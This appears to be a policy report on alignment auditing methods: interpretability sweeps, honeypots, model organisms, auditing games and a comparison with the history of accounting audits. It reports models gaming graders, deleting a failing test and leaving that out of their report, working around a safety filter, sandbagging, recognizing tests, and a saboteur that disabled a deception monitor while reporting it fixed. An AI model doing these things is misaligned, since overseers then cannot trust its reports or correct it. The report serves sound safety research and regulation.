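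Labels show only what a feature correlates with. To find out whether a pattern affects behavior, researchers use steering, which means adding the pattern to the activations while the model runs and seeing what changes. When Anthropic's researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview toward "peaceful" and "relaxed", it deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

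An activation oracle is a language model trained to take the activations from a single token and write a short description of what they represent. Anthropic calls its version an activation verbalizer. It can invent details, so researchers trust a theme that recurs across many tokens more than any one description.

In a sweep, auditors apply such tools to many transcripts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's team first listed concepts such as deception, cheating and awareness of being tested, and found the corresponding features. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's peak was in the top 1 percent of a comparison set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the team discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

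Some ordinary transcripts will always be in the top 1 percent, so a flag alone isn't a finding. The auditors have found something when the activations reveal a motive or knowledge that the model's words leave out. Anthropic gives an example from an early version of Opus 5, which had to check expense claims. The instructions didn't mention grading. The model noticed that one receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it said it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the verbalizer's output included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. An auditor who saw only the text would probably have thought the model was careless.

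Even with full access, a sweep's findings depend on the tool. In one training task, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its final report. The verbalizer picked up thoughts about a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and the researchers suspect its dictionary was too small to contain one. A team with only the autoencoder would have missed part of the motive.

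The meaning of an active feature can also be unclear. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around the block, and features for evasion and secrecy became active. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. An inspector who treated every active "deception" feature as proof of deceit would be wrong fairly often.

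For Opus 5, Anthropic ran its verbalizer on transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an earlier version of the model. This makes sense for explaining suspicious behavior, but it is poorly suited to finding a hidden goal that hasn't yet affected behavior, which is the case where looking inside the model ought to help most.

The earlier sample prescriptive rule requires "one interpretability sweep for deception and hidden goals". It doesn't specify which layers, tool, or concepts to use, how strong a signal must be to count, how many transcripts to cover, or whether they must come from the version that will be released. Someone could meet this requirement by checking ten labeled features in one layer on a hundred transcripts.

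### Honeypots and evaluation awareness

To use a honeypot, auditors choose a kind of misbehavior, stage an opportunity for it, run the model through the scenario many times, and count how often the model misbehaves. The Opus 5 audit included 163 scenarios that continued real work sessions. An automated screen had picked them as particularly good opportunities to subvert Anthropic and its safety research.

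The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on Opus 5 before release, and Anthropic published the results. The institute had the model act as a research agent inside an AI company to see whether it would compromise safety research. Opus 5 didn't do so unprompted. In a harder version, the institute started the model partway through a record in which it was already sabotaging the research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 0.1 percent of runs (2 of 1,482), compared with 13.6 percent for Mythos 5.

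A clean honeypot result may mean only that the model recognized the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of honeypots, but only when it doesn't suspect a test. In 200 honeypots that it doesn't recognize, auditors should expect about ten incidents. If it has a 95 percent chance of recognizing each one, they should expect an average of 0.5 incidents, and there is about a 61 percent chance that they see none. Running the same honeypots more often is an inefficient way to make up for this, and it doesn't help if the model recognizes every one.

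Auditors can count stated evaluation awareness by searching the model's replies and reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". To look for unstated awareness, Anthropic's team first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied its verbalizer to the token just before each of Mythos Preview's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write. In the "Aria" scenario, the model's replies gave no hint of suspicion, but one of the verbalizer's descriptions was "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity".

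The table shows measurements for two models from 2026. They depend heavily on what the evaluators counted.

| Model and setting | What the evaluators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, automated audit | Replies with signs of awareness, stated or not | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, automated audit | Separate conversations with unstated awareness | About 29% |
| Mythos Preview, automated audit | Whole sessions with some unstated awareness | More than half |
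| Mythos Preview, internal coding work | Replies with unstated awareness | About 0.3% |
| Opus 5, UK institute's sabotage test | How often the model mentioned a possible test | 9.8% |
| Opus 5, UK institute's comparison | Accuracy at telling real data from synthetic copies, when asked | 95% |

The first three rows describe the same audit. It could pass or fail a 10 percent cap on awareness depending on the unit used, so a regulator's rule would have to specify the unit. The figure for whole sessions is probably too high, because some investigators ended with a "debrief" that discussed the test openly. Anthropic also couldn't confidently classify another 9.4 percent of replies. The row for real coding work is the most useful comparison. It suggests that the verbalizer wasn't simply finding tests everywhere, although ordinary coding is much less dramatic than most audit scenarios.

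How often a model says it suspects a test is a poor guide to whether it can recognize one. Anthropic found in June that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. Opus 5, released a month later, did so less often than Sonnet 5, and the company doesn't know why. Yet when the UK institute showed models real deployment data beside a synthetic copy and asked which was which, Opus 5 did better than all four earlier models it was compared with. Opus 4.7 scored 72 percent, where guessing would give 50. Models may not use this ability unless asked, but the institute still said it couldn't be confident that good behavior in its tests would carry over to real use.

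Auditors try to correct for this in two main ways. One is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against test awareness, and a later add-on, Dish, goes further. Meridian Labs says Dish runs the model inside its real production software, with the real system prompt and tools, and the auditor interacts with it as a human user would. That leaves fewer artificial details for the model to notice.

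Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the average "realism win rate", which scores how well audit transcripts pass for real ones, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The models cheated about as often as before. Perhaps awareness of being tested had little effect on this kind of cheating, or perhaps the improved tests were still too easy to recognize.

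The other correction is to suppress the awareness inside the model, which requires white-box access. Anthropic's researchers recorded the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview on pairs of similar prompts, one describing an agent that recognizes a test and the other an agent that doesn't. They used the difference as a direction for test awareness and steered the model away from it during the audit. They did the same for awareness of monitoring and for behaving differently when watched. As a control, they also steered with unrelated directions, since any disturbance might change what a model does.

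Misaligned behavior increased moderately. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. This is fairly reassuring, because the model still behaved better under suppression than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. But the researchers could steer only so hard before the output began to degrade, and they can't be sure they removed all the awareness.

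A rule that required "200 honeypot tasks" would specify little beyond the number of tasks. The developer would still choose the bait, how realistic to make the setting, and whether to count runs in which the model identified a likely test. If the model identified 190 of the tasks as tests, the auditors would effectively have only ten valid tests.

### Comparisons with model organisms

Auditors use model organisms in two ways, and anyone writing a rule would have to specify which one. In the first, the organism serves as a reference, and auditors run the same tests on it, the original model without the planted flaw, and the model under audit. If the audited model's behavior or activations resemble the organism's, that is a finding. If the tests can't distinguish the organism from the original, a clean result for the audited model means very little.

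Auditors need a reference point because raw scores are hard to interpret. They usually compare a new model with its predecessors, but this can't reveal a flaw that the whole family shares. Anthropic found such a flaw in 2026. Some of its training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for getting in anyway. When the company built a test with similar screens, every production Claude model it tried looked for or guessed credentials in 100 percent of runs. A comparison with earlier models would have shown no change. A model organism trained to grab credentials would also have scored 100 percent, and that match would have alerted auditors. Anthropic instead discovered the problem because people were reading training transcripts.

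The second use is to test the auditors by measuring their detection rate. If a team misses most of the planted flaws, its assurance about a new model deserves little trust. The recipe-spoiling model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* and the 56 models in *AuditBench* both serve this purpose.

Making an organism requires training a model, ideally the one under audit, which usually only the developer has. Outside teams can practice on published organisms built from other models. A simpler substitute is to tell a model to misbehave without training it to. In SHADE-Arena, a test that Anthropic uses, evaluators instruct a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. This method tests the monitor fairly directly,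 but a model following an instruction to hide something may not resemble one that acquired a goal during training.

The trained versions have a similar weakness. Organisms contain only flaws that somebody thought to plant, and a few days of extra training may leave clearer traces than a goal that formed gradually over a whole training run. Organisms can also be less capable than the model they stand in for. Anthropic had a related problem when it checked new training tasks for loopholes before using them. It ran the checks with older models, which couldn't find some of the loopholes that the newer model exploited. A later review concluded that about half of its computer-use tasks rewarded cheating or left room for it. Similarly, an audit team could find the planted flaw in every organism built from last year's model and still miss a flaw that this year's model hides better.

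A rule that only required developers to "use model organisms" would let them choose the flaws, the starting model, how thoroughly to train the organism to conceal its flaw, whether the audit team works blind, and what detection rate is good enough. A developer could plant a flaw that the model reveals when asked, find it quickly, and report a detection rate of 100 percent.

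## Which methods find misalignment that was planted on purpose?

Most evidence about auditing methods comes from models with planted flaws. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. No method has worked well in all of these games, and auditors have done worse with some tools than with ordinary conversation.

### From human teams to automated auditors

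The recipe-spoiling model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* was the target of one such game in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that investigated it discovered its hidden objective. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model with one flaw. People can't play again once they have learned the answer, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

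Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start from scratch any number of times. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search the training data, and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and it tended to keep pursuing its early ideas. Anthropic raised the success rate to 42 percent by running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings, without a new method of looking inside the model.

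Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning this auditing game. An outside auditor without access to that data could not have run the searches.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behavior that a researcher has already named, and in 88 percent of runs its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other is a red-teaming agent that isn't told what to look for. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The investigator's 42 percent may also be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to score it.

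### The sandbagging games

Sandbagging means hiding an ability by underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute that was harder because the auditors also had to clear models that were not sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

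Both sandbaggers started as a large Llama model. The red team trained them to imitate a much smaller model when they underperformed, so their mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weak model. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting deception from a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They gave each of the three harmless models more than a 90 percent chance of sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not one of the three. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, which probably inflated these probabilities, but the ranking was still worse than chance. One of the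 harmless models was a copy of the small model the auditors used as their trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing.

Sheshadri and colleagues correctly cite this game as a case where black-box access was not enough, but the auditors also had white-box access. Their probes indicated deception in Cedar on task after task. The auditors didn't rely on them because the probes also reacted to double negatives, and nobody had a good way to correct for that. Under a rule that required deception probes, the auditors would have complied and still reached the same verdict.

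In the second phase the auditors had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They trained four of the five models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether the score jumped. Cedar's did, and the auditors now put its chance of sandbagging at 96 percent. They also withdrew their accusation against one harmless model. But they stopped suspecting Oak, which they had flagged in the first phase, because they ran out of time to try this training on hacking challenges. Later analysis found that the training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. In the end the auditors were right about two of the five models.

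Training on one correct answer to a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it also raised some harmless models' scores, by 10 points in one case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even without proof that it was there. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

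An earlier trial game suggests that the results depend heavily on the red team's effort. With simpler models and 40 hours, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. But the two games together covered ten models and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* gives a broader comparison, using 56 models made by training each of 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behavior in half of the models with demonstrations, which are chat transcripts in which an assistant acts that way. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents per behavior, which describe researchers discovering the behavior in the model.

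Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The weaker method shows the model only evasive answers, while the stronger one also shows it confessions as examples of what to avoid. Before this training, models made from documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models made from demonstrations on about 9 percent. After the stronger version, these rates fell to about 2 and 1 percent.

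The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could hold ordinary conversations with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behavior. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behavior |
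|---|---|
| Text completion, in automated batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in automated batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in automated batches | 51.6% |
| None (conversation only) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, one call at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In the batch versions, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than conversation.

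Results differed greatly between types of model. Where the concealment training was weaker, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9 percent success rate on models made from documents, against 40.2 percent for conversation alone. On models made from demonstrations, they made almost no difference (34.4 against 33.5 percent). Where the concealment training was stronger, they did worse than conversation alone, by 3.5 points on models made from documents and 3.8 on models made from demonstrations. On the hardest targets, which combined demonstrations with stronger concealment training, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

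Much of the lead of the winning tool, batched text completion, came from how the flaws were planted. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents about their flaws, which implies an average of only about 31 percent on the other two groups. A model trained on thousands of such documents may reproduce some of their text when it continues a raw passage. If a flaw arose by accident during training, there would probably be no such documents for the model to reproduce.

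White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One planted behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation, which appeared only when someone raised specific legislation. On the easiest type of model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also found the behavior in 15 runs with batched prefilling and 15 with batched text completion.

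None of the white-box tools helped the agent find another planted behavior, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker concealment training. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated them.

### Why useful evidence goes to waste

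Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

The simplest problem is that agents leave good tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the start of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

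Tools can also distract an agent from better work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents find one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the same agents found a behavior involving animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so this is not a fair test of Petri with scenarios written for the task. Steering toward honesty also distracted agents, because steered models often admitted to misalignment that they didn't have and the agents followed up these false confessions.

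The third problem is that agents can misinterpret useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognized the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but agents only asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this accurately, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

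Haiku 4.5 is far from the best investigator available, and a stronger agent might handle all three problems better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. They tuned their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker concealment training, which may partly explain why the tools did so poorly against the stronger kind.

*AuditBench* also can't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted flaw, and the agent gets ten guesses, so it isn't penalized for being too suspicious. False alarms accounted for three of the four errors in the first phase of the sandbagging game.

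### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Most of these experiments tested research tools, but Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic and trained three copies to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade an audit. The harmless comparisons were the starting model and a copy trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

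The automated red-teaming agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from about 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, the researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97 percent chance of trying to sabotage the company and each harmless model a less than 50 percent chance.

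In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur rewrote the functions that listed signs of deception and self-preservation so that they returned nothing, and reported that it had fixed the monitor.

On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually scored and summarized individual transcripts correctly, but its overall report left out the incriminating transcripts from the other two models, and those models' average scores were no higher than the harmless models'. Bowman identified both by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Under a rule that relied on the agent's report or average scores, two models that wrote openly about sabotage would have passed.

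The harmless models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out on scores alone if compared with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. The task was easy in other ways. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them, and each sometimes did something that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model that did only slightly worse work than it could would be much harder to catch.

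They also didn't test a saboteur that reliably recognizes audits. In one session, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the request might be a test. It then correctly refused the request, so its actions alone would have looked exemplary.

### What this means for a rule that names a tool

A developer told to "use an interpretability tool" could choose honesty steering, and would then find fewer flaws than if it had only talked to the model. Requiring a behavioral tool is no safer, since the agent did worse with Petri's default scenarios than without them. Requiring batched text completion, the tool with the best average, may not help either, because it loses most of its advantage on models trained from demonstrations, and nobody knows which type of test model a real misaligned model would resemble.

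The larger improvements came from how people used the tools, which a rule that listed only the names of methods would not cover. Pooling many agents' findings tripled Anthropic's success rate. In *AuditBench*, three otherwise useless tools became the best three when run in automated batches. Two hours of reading by a skilled person raised the number of saboteurs found from one to three. Permission to train the model also helped auditors in the sandbagging game, though they needed more hours to benefit fully.

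New methods also keep changing the ranking. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviors, then trained a small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59 percent of *AuditBench* runs, against 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison. The current *AuditBench* figure for batched text completion is 58.0 percent, so the real lead may be about one percentage point.

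The add-on also works best on behaviors added after the base model it was trained on, which limits its use on new models. When Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two behaviors already present in the base model, the share of answers that described them fell from 22–26 percent to 8–10 percent. On a replica of the recipe-spoiling model, it revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviors, up from 2 without it, but never the underlying aim of pleasing the reward model, which the human teams had to find in 2025.

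### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

Nearly all of these models got their flaws through narrow fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on one behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes only a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, so the flaw may be easier to find.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that mislead the researchers testing a tool. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined one released set of models that follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their developers had trained them to answer only yes or no, and when an auditor asked one for its reasons, it gave none.

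Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, which reads a model's likely next words from partway through its computation, on another set of 19 models. It revealed more about the planted behavior in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The logit lens added little in *AuditBench*, but given this correlation, that result may be partly due to the test models rather than the tool.

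The range of models is narrow too. *AuditBench*'s main results, both sandbaggers in the final game and most of the work on introspection adapters are based on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. *AuditBench* also has smaller versions built on Qwen 3 14B, but they may not all show their flaws clearly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used seven of them, after filtering for how clearly they showed the planted behavior.

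Methods that find planted flaws may also fail on behavior that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a similar tool that describes activations in words. They chose these three because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

Researchers collected odd behaviors that models showed on their own, such as a coding error caused by misleading names, and measured which changes to the prompt made each behavior more or less common. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given change would matter. Agents with a tool predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript, across two target models and three families of predicting agents.

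Karvonen and colleagues don't find the result encouraging, since simple behaviors with checkable causes should be the easier test. They advise treating claims about causes as only suggestive when the claims rest on such tools. Most of the behaviors tested were simpler than a hidden goal, so the tools might still do better on hidden goals, which matter most in an audit.

A method that involves training has shown more promise on unplanted behavior. Kane and colleagues train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while letting only a small share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency learns the behavior faster than one that doesn't. They tested a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5 percent of the parameters free to change, the behavior reached 64 percent of its level with all of them free. The figure was zero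 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large search had failed to draw out of the model. The auditor must already suspect a behavior to test for it, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

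## What is the case for naming methods in the rule?

No method has found planted flaws reliably enough for a legislator to depend on it. The arguments for naming methods anyway are mostly about what developers do when a thorough search is against their interests, and what an inspector can check. These arguments would have some force even if every available method were mediocre.

### Why a developer might prefer a weak search

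Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms look less hard when a finding would hurt them, and this applies directly to alignment audits. A developer can choose to search weakly, which is usually called strategic ignorance, and if it finds nothing, it can release on schedule and truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled a version of this for ordinary products. Each firm in their model can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can keep a bad result quiet. Customers distrust silence, but they can't tell whether the firm is hiding something or never ran the test, so silence costs the firm less than disclosing a bad result would. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm loses that option, so the test is worth less to it and fewer firms pay for one.

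A duty to disclose can therefore leave the public knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell note that this problem would disappear if government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, because a firm could no longer avoid bad news by not testing. They think regulators know too little to do this well.

An example with invented figures shows when a duty to act on findings would discourage a thorough alignment audit. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and retraining it would cost the developer $100 million. If nobody finds the goal, the developer expects to lose $40 million from the resulting incidents, and other people bear the rest of the harm. A thorough audit would find the goal 80 percent of the time, and a weak one 20 percent.

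With the thorough audit, the developer's expected loss is 0.08 × $100 million + 0.02 × $40 million, or $8.8 million. With the weak audit, it is 0.02 × $100 million + 0.08 × $40 million, or $5.2 million. So the developer expects to save $3.6 million by choosing the weak audit, even if both audits cost the same to run. The result reverses if the developer expects to lose more from an undetected flaw than from fixing it. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary defects, but less so for a catastrophe whose costs no company could pay.

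A named minimum rules out the weakest searches. It may also help developers that would like to search harder but worry about their rivals. In *Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay on catching misalignment, Sam Bowman writes that deeper investigation is prudent if a developer has reasonable assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks. A minimum that binds everyone would provide some of that assurance.

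However, a developer can carry out a named method with little effort. A rule can prevent this by setting the amount of testing as well as the method, but then it covers only what it specifies. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

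This reply is strong against a rule that lists only names but weaker against the general idea of naming methods. Even a half-hearted sweep leaves records and may turn up something that the staff can't easily ignore, while a developer that never ran one has no such records or findings.

### What an inspector can see

A named method is easier to enforce because an inspector can confirm that a developer ran a sweep, but not that its model has no hidden goal. A regulator can penalize a developer for skipping the sweep without proving that the model was dangerous or that the omission caused harm. Under a management-based rule, the regulator would first have to show that the developer's plan was unreasonable.

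The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, defends its standards on similar grounds. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), it explains that investors can't easily tell when an auditor has done poor work. The company under audit also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to please it. When the auditor's duties are explicit, inspectors can hold the auditor to them.

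Auditors may put their effort into whatever is easy to check even without a rule that names methods. In the American Institute of Accountants' *Members' Comments on the McKesson & Robbins Case* (1939), an accountant from Georgia complained that auditors spent a great deal of time verifying perhaps $3 million in cash and practically none checking whether $40 million of inventory existed. The fraud that prompted his letter led to the best-known case of a profession deciding to name its methods.

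### McKesson & Robbins

The American drug company McKesson & Robbins listed about $44 million of inventory and $26 million of receivables (money owed by customers) on its balance sheet for the end of 1937. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, told its members that about $10 million of the inventory and $9 million of the receivables did not exist. The president and three of his brothers, all using assumed names, had allegedly invented a trade in crude drugs. Dummy companies posed as the suppliers, the sales agent and the bank, and forged papers documented each transaction.

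The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They checked the receivables against invoices, shipping records and bank statements, many of which were forged, but never wrote to the customers to ask what they owed. The president asked them not to when they raised the idea, and they thought it unnecessary anyway because the accounts looked excellent. For the inventory, they at first relied on lists signed by employees. Time's *Trade Drug Mystery* recounts how directors and the company's treasurer pieced the fraud together in 1938. A rule that fixed only the number of audit hours would not have helped much.

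In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants named two methods that auditors had to use where the sums were significant. Auditors had to ask debtors directly what they owed, which accountants call confirmation, and attend when the company counted its inventory. The Institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reprints the final wording, which required both methods "wherever practicable and reasonable" and let the auditor decide how many debtors to contact.

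These methods may not have exposed McKesson as surely as the usual story suggests. From 1935 the company claimed that five Canadian suppliers were holding its drugs, and the auditors received forged written confirmations in the suppliers' names, by mail, at their own offices. The new rule still accepted a letter from an outside custodian, although it required further inquiries if the amount was large. Before 1935 the drugs were supposedly in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and an auditor who watched the count there would have been much harder to fool.

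There is little evidence of what the two methods went on to catch. The American Institute of Accountants' *Experiences with Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1940) records a meeting held a year after the change. An auditor from Philadelphia said that confirmation had uncovered "several shortages", but this was under a New Jersey rule that made auditors confirm 10 percent of the taxes and water bills owed to a town. Others described problems. Some large retailers would not say what they owed, and the speaker on receivables admitted that he had no answer. Another member feared that the profession had too few people to watch every count on December 31. The speaker on inventories replied that at one plant two men could count about two thirds of the stock, by value, in a day.

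In its 2023 filing, the PCAOB cited several frauds that properly performed confirmation might have exposed. But it had too little data to measure the benefits, and nobody can count the frauds that the requirement deterred.

The methods did become routine. From 1942 until the early 1970s, an auditor who had not confirmed receivables had to say so in the audit report, and confirmation is now part of nearly every audit. But PCAOB inspectors have found firms, large and small, that did it badly, letting the client's own staff send the requests or receive the replies, or never checking where an electronic reply came from. Critics of named methods predict this kind of weak compliance. However, the inspectors could detect it because the standard described a step that they could compare with what the auditor had done.

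The sharpest criticism came from GAO (2009), the auditing arm of Congress, which objected that the requirement replaces an auditor's judgment with a presumption that one procedure is best. An auditor may then spend too much time confirming low-risk accounts and too little looking for collusion between a company and its customers, who can confirm a false balance. GAO also pointed out that the international standard doesn't require confirmation of any particular account, and that the PCAOB had offered no evidence for keeping the requirement after 70 years of experience with it.

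The PCAOB kept this duty but made it more flexible in *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The standard extends the duty to cash held by third parties and lets auditors replace confirmation with direct access to an outside party's records. If neither is feasible for receivables, the auditor can use other tests but must document why. The auditor must also tell the company's audit committee about any significant risk in these accounts that neither kind of direct evidence covered. For inventory, *AS 2510* still treats attending the count as the normal procedure, and an auditor who skips it has "the burden of justifying the opinion expressed".

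The United States has required the same two methods for more than 80 years, though its rules have become more explicit about how auditors may depart from them. This is a reasonable precedent for naming a default method and making the auditor justify leaving it out. It is a weaker precedent for choosing the methods for alignment audits now. Accountants in 1939 already knew that counting inventory was a good way to check that it existed, because a count tests the company's books against something outside them. A model's answers are a bit like the company's books, and alignment auditors have no outside check nearly as dependable as a count.

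### Comparing one developer with another

If every developer ran the same 200 honeypots, a regulator could compare a model that misbehaved in 2 of them with one that misbehaved in 20, and compare each model with its predecessor. Results published under current laws mostly can't be compared in these ways.

But a common test is fair only if the models recognize it as a test equally often. Suppose the first model recognized 180 of the 200 honeypots and behaved well in all of those, but misbehaved in 2 of the 20 it took for real, or 10 percent. If the second model recognized none, its rate was also 10 percent. The raw scores would be 1 percent and 10 percent, which would make the first model look ten times safer.

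The same method can also give very different results when different investigators use it, as text completion did in *AuditBench*. A rule meant to make results comparable would therefore have to specify the tasks, the investigator model and the number of runs, as well as name the method. The more closely it specified them, the easier it would be for developers to train models that pass. This makes shared tests more useful for tracking an industry over time than for catching a model that hides its goals.

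### Several unlike methods

Bowman's essay proposes that a developer train a model and audit it with many methods at once. If any method finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release. Bowman doesn't think any single method is robust enough to rely on, but he expects that half a dozen, each backed by substantial engineering effort, would catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in early systems of roughly human-expert ability.

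This depends on the defenses being "largely-independent". Suppose two methods each find half of all flaws. If their failures are independent, both miss a flaw 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the time, so together they find 75 percent. If they fail on the same models, the second adds nothing and they still find 50 percent. In general, they find 75 − 25ρ percent, where ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

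The next table extends the calculation to more methods, each of which finds half of all flaws on its own. In the middle column, every method misses the same fifth of the flaws, and the methods fail independently on the rest.

| Number of methods | Independent failures | One flaw in five invisible to all | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 76% | 50% |
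| 6 | 98% | 80% | 50% |

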